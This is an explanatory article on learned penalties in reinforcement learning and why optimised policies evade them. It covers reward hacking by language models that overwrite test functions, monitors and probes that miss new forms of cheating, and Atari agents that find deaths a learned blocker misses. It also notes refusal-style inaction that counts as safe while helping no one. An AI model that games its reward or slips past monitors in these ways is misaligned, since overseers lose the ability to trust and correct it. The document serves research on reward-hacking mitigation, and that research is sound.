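# Learned penalties in reinforcement learning and the policies that find routes around them

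## What a learned penalty is and how a policy is trained against it

A learned penalty is a trained model that reduces a reinforcement-learning agent's reward whenever it classifies the agent's behaviour as bad. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built an early one for the Atari game Road Runner in *Trial without Error*. Their classifier, trained on a human overseer's decisions, blocked moves that were about to lose the agent a life and penalised the agent for trying them. The classifier did well on held-out examples, and for millions of frames the agent seldom died. Then the agent found a way to die in a corner of the screen that earned more points than playing on, and the classifier did not recognise it.

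### How the penalty enters training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more common. What the algorithm adjusts is the *policy*: the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions or a language model its answers. A designer who wants a task done, but not by certain means, can fold both wishes into one number:

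total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

The penalty is the output of the penalty model, for instance 1 for behaviour that it flags and 0 for everything else. In that case, the weight λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each flag.

Some real numbers help here. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flaw in the marking: an answer could overwrite the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving anything. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high measured reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Passing the tests earned 3.0 and code that compiled earned another 0.5, so a hack paid 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Suppose a monitor charges 3.0 for every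 flag and is right 90% of the time, on hacks and honest answers alike. The expected rewards are:

hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

These match the values Wong and colleagues give, and with them, honest work earns more reward on average than hacking. But if the monitor catches some style of hack less than 75% of the time, hacking in that style earns more than trying to solve the problem, even if the monitor still catches 90% of the hacks its designers collected.

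Training finds such a style without anyone looking for it. The algorithm in these experiments samples sixteen answers to the same problem and compares each with the group's average. If all sixteen are hacks and the monitor catches fifteen, those fifteen score 0.5 each and the missed one keeps its 3.5. The average is about 0.7, so the missed hack is almost three points above it, and the update makes whatever was distinctive about that answer more likely next time. This can happen even if the policy has no notion of a monitor. Each run scored 256 answers per step for 400 steps, or about 100,000 answers in total. Saunders and colleagues similarly described their agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

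*Optimisation pressure* is how intensively training searches for high reward. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, the number of samples drawn, or the distance between the trained policy and the one it started as. They usually measure that distance with the *KL divergence* between the two policies' distributions of behaviour, which is zero when the policies behave identically and large when the trained policy often does what the starting policy almost never did. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a broader notion of optimisation pressure, the range of policies effectively open to the agent, which also grows with network size, the fineness of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

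Many training set-ups also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a standard objective for language models, which is to maximise the learned reward minus a weight β times the KL divergence, while keeping the average learned cost under a cap. The KL term keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour, where the learned models are more likely to be right.

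Setting λ is awkward. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, described the dilemma for an agent that must reach a target without hitting obstacles: a low collision penalty can lead to reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on visual input, tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 and got widely different trade-offs between reward and cost. The alternative is to let λ move during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes that version as

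reward − λ × (cost − d)

where d is the highest average cost that the designers will tolerate. While the measured cost is above d, λ rises; once the cost drops below d, λ falls. This spares the designers the guesswork, but λ responds only to cost that the penalty model registers. If the policy moves to a kind of harm that the model scores as harmless, the measured average goes down and λ relaxes with it.

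### Where penalties come from and how developers check them

The Road Runner classifier is a neural network trained on human labels. A person watched the game for about four and a half hours, and a dataset recorded every situation, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The network learned to reproduce the person's decisions.

Penalties can also come from preferences. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to mark a language model's answers as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, and to rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained one model and the harmlessness data trained another, the "cost model", which is a learned penalty under another name. Both rest on the same assumption about how people compare two answers, A and B:

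probability that annotators put A above B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. For the cost model, the answer ranked "above" is the more harmful one, so fitting the formula to the rankings pushes the cost of the worse answer over that of the better one. The rankings determine only differences in cost, but a penalty also needs a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term based on the safe and unsafe labels, which pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

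Two other methods need fewer new labels, or none. A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, and a developer can turn one into a penalty by writing a prompt. Wong and colleagues wrote a judge prompt that described the programming task and reward hacking in general terms, left out the actual loophole, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. They also used *probes*, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activations (the numbers passing between its layers) as input instead of its text. They trained their main probes on datasets other than the programming problems.

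Before training the policy, developers measure the penalty's accuracy on examples held back from its training. They look separately at false negatives, the bad cases it lets through, because these do the most harm. Choosing a threshold means trading false negatives against false alarms. Saunders and colleagues set theirs to let through as few fatal moves as possible and accepted extra false alarms. Wong and colleagues aimed to flag about 5% of harmless examples. Developers may also write difficult cases by hand. In the last two of their three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the language model, then added to the data the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

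Held-out examples and hand-written attacks are both *fixed test sets*, meaning cases that someone chose before training the policy and that do not change in response to it. They do not rule out *untested routes*, which are ways of getting reward by bad behaviour that the test cases did not cover and the penalty does not catch, such as using the corner of the Road Runner screen.

A penalty can score very well on such checks and still be useless in training, even where the policy does not evade it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared two penalties in a simulated customer-service task. One came from hard-coded rules, and the other from a critic, a copy of the policy's own language model that reviewed the policy's actions. The critic caught every violation that the rules caught, and 94% of its flags were correct. Training against the rules left 0.38 violations per episode, while training against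 the critic left 0.94, and the policy never completed the task. A frozen copy of the critic did just as badly, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the critic's false alarms, about 6%, rather than to drift in the critic. Each penalty had only three runs, and the average success of 0.33 under the rules, with a spread of 0.47, looks like one run that succeeded and two that did not. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although training against the critic failed in the same way in all three runs.

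### Why evidence on reward models bears on penalties

A *reward model* is a model trained on human or machine judgements to score behaviour, and its score serves as the reward. Researchers have spent longer studying policies trained against reward models than policies trained against learned penalties, and have studied them in more detail. Their findings carry over to penalties because the training algorithm uses only the total of the task reward and the penalty. A policy can raise that total equally well by fooling a model into giving points or by fooling one into not taking them away. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy trains against a single evaluator that imperfectly represents what people want, whether the scores come from a model of human preferences, an AI judge or a program that checks answers. Reward models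 and learned penalties can also be built in much the same way, as in *Safe RLHF*, where the two models share a formula and differ mainly in the rankings used to train them.

Work on reward models distinguishes the *proxy score*, which the policy trains to raise, from the *reference score*, a more trusted score that is kept out of training and stands in for true quality. Many papers call the reference score the gold score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) sketched a typical failure, in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. With a learned penalty, the proxy is the total after deductions, and the reference might come from a person who reads a sample of the policy's behaviour to check whether it did what the penalty is meant to prevent.

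A policy can avoid almost any penalty by doing nothing, which rarely earns a reward. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained a model to prove theorems with a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for finished proofs, its success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no faulty steps. Keeping a task reward does not always prevent this. In a simulated airline's customer service, generic rules such as confirming before acting led the policy to stop making the risky calls altogether, even though the job required them. Dai and colleagues noted a similar problem in language models, where a refusal to answer can count as safe but help no one. In an Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting little, and some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the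 clock kept running.

A falling number of flags may therefore mean that the policy has learned to behave well, to evade the penalty, or to do nothing, and only the last of these is likely to show up in the task reward. More hopefully, a policy that collects no flags has nothing more to gain from the penalty model, whereas a reward model usually has no maximum score, so training can keep pushing against it indefinitely. If permitted behaviour earns a high reward, the pressure to evade the penalty may run out. It persists when the bad behaviour earns more than anything permitted, which is the situation penalties exist for.

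### Three sources of failure

A policy trained under a penalty may still behave badly because of the penalty model's *error on unfamiliar behaviour*. In that case, the model is right about the cases its designers had in mind, but the policy has moved to others. Wong and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy to write short biographies and it learned to pad them with invented facts. Their probe caught 68% of the bad cases in the data it had learned from, but only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during the policy's training.

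A *wrong measure* fails even when it is calculated exactly. Pan and colleagues simulated cars merging onto a motorway, where a policy controlled some of the cars. The aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped cars also raised the average journey time. The reward used no classifier that the policy could fool, and measuring speed more accurately would not have changed the result.

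The remaining possibility is a *penalty too small* to outweigh the gain. In the programming example, halving the penalty to 1.5 makes a hack worth 2.15 and an honest attempt 1.40, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. Wong and colleagues observed the same thing with real probes and judges. At low penalty weights, the policy learned to hack despite the penalty, without first learning to evade the monitor. Earlier, Pan and colleagues found that too small a penalty for changing lanes in their traffic simulator led to policies that scored worse on the true objective.

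Nobody knows how common each of these faults is. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards by hand. Four only had the wrong weights, and the true reward fell in one case. The other five measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in too narrow a place, and the true reward fell in four cases. This is weak evidence that wrong measures are more dangerous than wrong weights, because the result depends on how far off the researchers chose to set the weights, and none of the nine involved a learned model that could err on unfamiliar behaviour.

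The right fix depends on why the penalty fails. A larger λ fixes a penalty that is too small. It doesn't fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing, and it can make matters worse when the problem is unfamiliar behaviour, because the policy gains more from each flag it avoids. More labelled examples help with unfamiliar behaviour, at least for the behaviour they show.

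## Why passing a fixed set of tests does not bound an optimised policy

The error rate from a fixed test set is an average over the cases the testers chose. It predicts how accurate a penalty will be on similar behaviour in similar proportions. Training shifts those proportions towards whatever scores well, which often includes bad behaviour the penalty misses. An error that barely affected the test result can therefore determine most of what the policy does.

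### An example with three routes

Suppose ordinary routes earn a policy a reward of 1 and harmful routes earn 2. The penalty subtracts 5 from the harmful routes it catches, leaving −3, but those it misses keep the 2. Before training, the policy takes ordinary routes 99% of the time, harmful routes that the penalty catches 0.9% of the time, and harmful routes that it misses 0.1% of the time.

Now train this policy with a KL term of weight β, which holds it near its starting behaviour. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the standard formula for where such training ends up if it reaches its optimum:

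final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and exp(x) is e^x. Lowering β lets the policy move further, which raises the optimisation pressure. At β = 0.2, ordinary routes get a weight of 0.99 × e^5, or about 147, missed routes get 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, and caught routes get almost nothing. Missed routes therefore make up 22/169, or 13%, of the policy's behaviour.

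The table gives the results for three values of β. The last row gives the true reward, assuming that every harmful route does 5 points of damage, whether or not the penalty applies to it.

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes | 99% | 99.7% | 87% | 4% |
| Harmful, caught | 0.9% | 0.02% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Harmful, missed | 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| Average reward in training | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.96 |
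| Average true reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.48 | −2.83 |

At β = 1, the penalty reduces the total share of harmful behaviour from 1% in the starting policy to about 0.3%. At β = 0.1, with the same penalty, the policy's behaviour is almost entirely harmful. The number of flags falls steadily and the training reward rises steadily as β decreases, so a designer monitoring either one would see no sign of the problem.

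The true reward rises slightly before it collapses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the *hacking threshold* and proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward can have at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. In this example, the threshold is at about β = 1.4. Researchers have measured curves of the same general shape with real reward models.

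If testers draw 1,000 random samples from the starting policy, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none contains a missed route. If one does, they will probably still report that the penalty is right about 99.9% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the chance of seeing no missed route drops below 1%. But if the missed routes were a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000, 5,000 samples would have a 95% chance of containing none, and the optimised policy would still take these routes about 18% of the time at β = 0.1.

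Training also draws more samples than most testers do. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs sampled about 100,000 answers, so a route around the penalty that appears in one answer in a thousand would turn up about 100 times, even if it never became more common.

### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem about this kind of failure. In the paper, *regret* is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. An *error-regret mismatch* occurs when a reward model has a low error on the data distribution but the policy that scores highest under that model has a high regret. The three routes fit this description. Averaged over the starting policy, the training reward is wrong by 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points, but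 at β = 0.1 the trained policy's regret is about 0.96.

In ordinary machine learning, a low error on a large enough test implies a low error in use, provided the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later face. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because the policy determines which cases the reward model will face. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, attributes the problem to developers first estimating the objective from data and then optimising adaptively against that estimate.

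Fluri and colleagues ask which data distributions are safe. Given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated regret L, a distribution is safe if every reward model with average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L.

A low enough error does guarantee low regret if the distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the error in each case must shrink too, until the learned reward and the true reward agree on which policies are best.

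The permitted average error depends on the probability of the rarest case. If that probability is one in a million, a reward model can be completely wrong about the case and add only a millionth of the reward's range to its average error. To rule out such a mistake, the average error has to be below that millionth. The limit is far lower for language. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can give about 10^47 different answers ten tokens long, and at least one of them must have a probability of 10^−47 or less. Fluri and colleagues also show that their bound cannot be loosened much.

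In practice, a developer must fix the allowed average error ε first. A data distribution is then unsafe whenever it rarely covers the behaviour of some bad policy. The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward except on the actions the bad policy takes, where it gives a very high reward. Those actions are rare in the data, so the average error stays under ε even though the model now ranks the bad policy as the best one.

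In his summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to dangerous questions. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Hardly any training examples will use that style, so the reward model can give harmful answers written in it a high score and still do well on its test.

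Adding cat emojis to the training data would fix that one style. But suppose there are a thousand harmful styles with no answers in common. Their shares of any training data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one style makes up no more than a thousandth of it. If the allowed error ε is larger than that, a model could get that whole style wrong and stay within ε, so no training distribution is safe. The theorem shows that a model could make these mistakes, but it doesn't show that a model trained on many harmful styles would make them on a new one.

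Fluri and colleagues also found that, for training without a KL term or anything similar, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. But working out the inequalities requires the true reward, which developers who need to learn a reward don't have.

### What the KL term can and cannot do

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for training that keeps the policy near a reference policy. In the standard set-up for language models, with a KL term and a reward model trained on human preferences, the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. This is surprising at first, since the KL term is meant to keep the policy away from rare answers.

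By the formula from the worked example, an answer with starting probability p becomes about as likely as all the others combined when its reward exceeds theirs by roughly β × ln(1/p). This gap grows slowly as p shrinks. At β = 1, a one-in-a-million answer needs about 14 extra points and a one-in-a-billion answer needs about 21. If the reward model gives those points by mistake, they add about 14 millionths of a point to its average error in the first case and 21 billionths in the second. The reward model therefore has to overrate a rarer answer by more, but the overrating shows up less in a test.

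This depends on a reward model that can overstate the reward by 21 points, and the theorem allows any reward model. A penalty that only subtracts can't add undeserved points. In the worked example, a missed route has a lead of 1 point over an ordinary one, but at β = 1 it would need a lead of 6.9 to become equally likely. With a capped task reward, a KL term therefore protects against routes that are rare enough, but it also holds back good changes to the policy.

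The KL penalty is also imprecise. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence adds up all changes in behaviour regardless of their direction, so a policy can exploit a rare flaw with only a small increase in divergence. Moving 13% of the behaviour to missed routes, as at β = 0.2, produces a KL divergence of only about 0.5, while moving all of it produces 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

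Other measures of distance penalise the move more heavily. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence depends on how many times more likely a behaviour has become, without taking the logarithm, so the complete move to missed routes would score 999. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, Huang and colleagues showed earlier that χ² regularisation gives guarantees that KL regularisation cannot.

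But a harsher distance term may also rule out the behaviour the designers want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test of this in small grid worlds. For each world, the researchers trained a safe policy and froze it, trained a second that hacked the reward, and trained a third on the true reward. They then looked for a weight on the distance from the safe policy that would rank the third policy above both others. They tried KL and a version of χ², and in many cases no such weight existed, because a weight strong enough to rank the hacking policy last also ranked the frozen policy first.

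### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The regret results concern how far a policy can fall short on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines the stricter question of whether a proxy ever ranks two policies in the wrong order. It calls a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* if no policy scores strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward, so ties under either are allowed.

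The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If it earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it will sometimes be indifferent where the owner isn't, but it will never strictly prefer a worse plan. So a proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable.

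However, this holds only while the robot chooses among eight fixed plans. If it can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.8.

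The general theorem holds for the same reason. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If these frequencies are treated as coordinates in a space, each reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. When policies can vary freely in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that score every policy the same or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

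Considering only policies that score near the top on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help either, because both groups still allow small steps in every direction. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy normally exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result by adding an exception for when the frequencies of all the listed policies lie on a single line.

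A learned penalty trained on labels will not match the true harm exactly, so the total reward is almost certainly hackable in this sense. A designer learns little from this, because the definition treats a reversal that loses a millionth of a point the same as one that loses everything. It also counts reversals that nobody would worry about, where the proxy gives a low score to some elaborate and wonderful behaviour. The paper's example is solving climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do. The paper also states plainly that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

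*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) offers a definition closer to what happens in practice. It starts from a reference distribution of behaviour where the proxy is a reasonable guide. Under this definition, a system is reward hacking when pursuing the proxy takes it outside that distribution and makes it worse at the true objective.

### Reward hacking as compression

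Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why proxies have such gaps. People want many things from an answer, including truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward compresses these into a single score, and many different behaviours get the same score. A valid proof and an invented argument may both get full marks. In the worked example, the penalty is zero for both ordinary routes and the harmful routes it misses.

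Compression creates the blind spots, and optimisation pushes the policy into them because a high score is often easier to get there. Wang and colleagues add a third process, *co-adaptation*, in which the policy and the evaluator adjust to each other during training and may settle on a shared blind spot instead of removing it. Freezing the penalty throughout training prevents co-adaptation but not the other two processes.

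This is a persuasive account of where untested routes come from. Wang and colleagues also describe hacking as the inevitable result of optimising a compressed objective, which seems too strong. The cleaning robot's reward ignored an entire room, yet nothing went wrong as long as the robot kept to fixed plans. Hacking depends on whether a behaviour that shares a score with good behaviour is both harmful and more profitable, and the hypothesis cannot be used to calculate that in advance.

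Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion using a model from economics. They treat the agent as a worker with limited effort whose employer can check only some aspects of the work. From five axioms, they prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into the unchecked aspects. They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools rises much faster than the capacity to check them (ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950). However, one of the axioms is that optimisation is effective, and how effectively real training runs find gaps in the checks is disputed.

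### From possible to likely

These results all show that failure is possible. Fluri and colleagues call a distribution unsafe if even one bad reward model would pass the test, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describes the results as weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. Failure becomes likely only if a route the tests missed scores higher than the alternatives and the search reaches it.

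Both conditions matter in the worked example. If ordinary routes earned 2 instead of 1, the missed routes would have no advantage, and their share would stay near 0.1% at every value of β. If the missed routes kept their advantage but started at a probability of one in a billion, they would make up only about 0.002% of behaviour even at β = 0.1.

Real training is less thorough than the formula because a policy can learn only from what it samples. In a run of 100,000 answers, a one-in-a-million route has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once if its probability stays the same. But training can make similar, less harmful behaviour more common, which can make the route more likely too, so the starting probability is only a rough guide.

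Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers support this view. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes random errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on the question and the answer. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so the error rate can change during training.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. They describe experiments in which researchers planted systematic errors in a verifier for simple arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger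 that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it brought too little reward. The harm tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the policy initially used it.

Random errors are far less dangerous. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that, with random errors, training moves in the right direction if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a policy reached a peak score of 0.869 with random error rates of 30% in both directions, compared with 0.892 at 5%.

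The penalty in the worked example catches 90% of harmful behaviour. Suppose another penalty also catches 90% but misses at random, so that any harmful route might be missed on one occasion and caught on the next. Every harmful route then earns 2 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 on average, and training drives all of them out at every value of β in the table. A test that scores each sample once would not distinguish the two penalties.

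Errors that arise naturally probably fall somewhere in between. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers training on programming problems whose test suites were unintentionally too lenient. On average, wrong answers did not become more common during training. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs. These bugs clustered in particular tasks, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed them.

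### Adding another check

When a check misses some cases, adding a second one can help a great deal. For instance, a verifier might run the tests while a monitor looks through the policy's reasoning for signs of cheating. If a second monitor caught nine in ten of the routes that the penalty in the worked example misses, their share at β = 0.2 would fall from 13% to 1.5%.

At β = 0.1, though, it would fall only from 96% to 69%. A verifier plus a monitor is still an imperfect reward, and the routes that remain are the ones both checks miss. One can argue that patching must fail in the long run, because agents take on longer tasks with more possible actions, which adds routes to cover, while the search gets stronger every year. Going from β = 0.2 to β = 0.1 multiplies the odds that the policy takes a missed route by e^5, or about 148, so the designers would have to make missed routes about 148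 times rarer to compensate. They have a limited supply of human judgements about what counts as cheating, whereas the policy can generate new attempts for as long as the computing budget lasts. Retraining the penalty on the policy's latest routes helps, but someone still has to decide which ambiguous cases count as cheating.

The argument holds for unlimited optimisation, but every training run is limited. A penalty therefore only has to make honest work the most rewarded of the routes that the search can reach. It doesn't need to judge every possible behaviour correctly. Designers can reduce the reward for cheating or make sure that honest work is rewarded. The second is easy to neglect. If a missing file or a broken test makes a task impossible, honest work gets no reward, and any route that the penalty misses becomes the best one available, however small its reward.

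The disagreement is therefore about how much optimisation it takes to get from the starting policy to the nearest profitable route that the penalty misses, and whether designers can increase that amount faster than training gets stronger. Samples from the starting policy provide little evidence about either, because they consist almost entirely of behaviour that is already common.

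## Atari and SafeLife: early agents that got round their penalties

The agent that Saunders and colleagues trained on Road Runner took about 16 million frames of play to find a rewarding route that the classifier missed. None of the agents they tested in Pong got past a classifier built the same way.

### The Blocker

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a game without ever making certain mistakes, which they called catastrophes, even at the start of training. For the first few hours, a person blocked and penalized moves that would cause one, and the game received the agent's next choice or a fixed safe move instead. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the person's decisions. It took over the blocking and the penalties for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

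The Blocker gives each proposed move a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any move that scores above a threshold. The researchers started with a very low threshold, which also blocks many harmless moves, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. This gives roughly the strictest setting that still allows learning. But a dangerous move that the Blocker wrongly scores near zero gets through at almost any threshold.

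Blocking is stronger than a penalty because the agent gains nothing from a blocked catastrophe, even if the penalty is small. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than any reward the agent could earn in the rest of an episode, so a penalised catastrophe could never increase the agent's total reward. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game, but the rate never seemed to reach zero.

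In Pong, agents kept attempting catastrophic moves because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it stopped seeing examples of it, and further training could overwrite that learning. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its top-ranked move. A policy may therefore return to the bad behaviour from time to time even when the penalty is accurate and large enough.

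### Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. The person labelled about 120 examples of it. The Blocker then stopped every attempt, and the agent still mastered Pong. Saunders and colleagues also tested the same Blocker on agents with other network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and an agent first trained on a version of Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt by these agents too.

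The catastrophe-seeking agent was a harder test than a held-out set because it behaved very differently from the agent in the Blocker's training data. But its earlier training had rewarded it for entering the zone and, judging by the description, not for getting past the Blocker. So it was not quite a *trained attacker*, meaning a policy trained to find behaviour that a given penalty handles wrongly.

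In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and the Blocker again stopped every such shot. Collecting the training data was harder. The agent started on the left of the screen, and after the person blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the person would have had to label for 70 hours to get examples at all three barriers, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This worked because they knew in advance which situations were missing from the data.

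In Road Runner, a bird collects seed while running from a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on Level 1. Agents trained on this game often learn to die at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1. They earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The Blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit.

After 16 million frames, though, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the Blocker failed because this position looks unlike the others. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different ways past an even earlier version of the Blocker. The short version of the paper, published in 2018, covers only Pong and Space Invaders, where the method succeeded.

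### Repairing the Road Runner Blocker

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

This is a large improvement for 20 minutes' work. The researchers describe correcting old labels, not adding new examples, so some of the Blocker's original failure was probably due to bad labels rather than to the corner looking unfamiliar.

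A rate of 0.0001 still means one death in every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over 16 million frames. The average doesn't show whether those deaths were scattered accidents or the start of another exploit, or how the new Blocker would do against a fresh agent trained for longer.

A fix can also remove an exploit without correcting what the model has learned. *value generalisation value correction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy game where the player saves people by getting them off the right side of the screen. A reward model trained to recognise rescues was close to perfect on held-out examples, but it had mostly learned to detect the yellow score bar growing. When a person exploded, the game showed a large yellow frowning face over the score bar. The reward model scored this even higher than a rescue, so the agent learned to blow everyone up. Adding the exploited frames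 to the training data as negative examples stopped this behaviour.

A reader then reran the experiment and tested the repaired model on two kinds of artificial frame. The model still gave almost no reward for a rescue in which the bar stayed still, and its score for a growing bar without a rescue had barely changed (0.578 before the repair and 0.597 after). The reader suggested that negative examples can't teach the model what a rescue is, because in real play the bar grows at every rescue. Training it on artificial frames that showed rescues with a frozen bar, labelled as positive, improved both results. This is one reader's test of a very small model, but a penalty that developers patch with examples of its latest failure could have the same problem.

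Collecting more labels can be expensive as well. In Pong, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe while the person was watching. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, that fell to about one in 100,000. At 0.8 seconds per frame, collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days.

Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training to collect examples faster. Two later papers kept the learned Blocker but combined it with an agent that plans using a model of its environment. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) noted that a good Blocker can still need a lot of data. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) trained several Blockers together to estimate how uncertain their predictions were. This could help in unfamiliar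 situations if the Blockers don't all make the same mistake.

### Why the Pong Blocker held

The Pong catastrophe is easy to recognise because it depends on the height of one paddle against a fixed background, so 120 examples may cover nearly every way of entering the zone. In Road Runner, the bird can meet the coyote in many places on a scrolling screen, and a few hours of early play included only some of them.

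Dying in Road Runner could also raise the agent's score, whereas entering the Pong zone didn't, except perhaps when it let the agent return a low ball. The early part of the Road Runner run suggests that this difference mattered. Deaths spiked several times before the agent found the corner, so the Blocker was already missing some of them. But reward fell during those spikes, and deaths became rare again. They became common only when the agent found a death that the Blocker missed and that raised its score, as we would expect from the worked example in the previous section.

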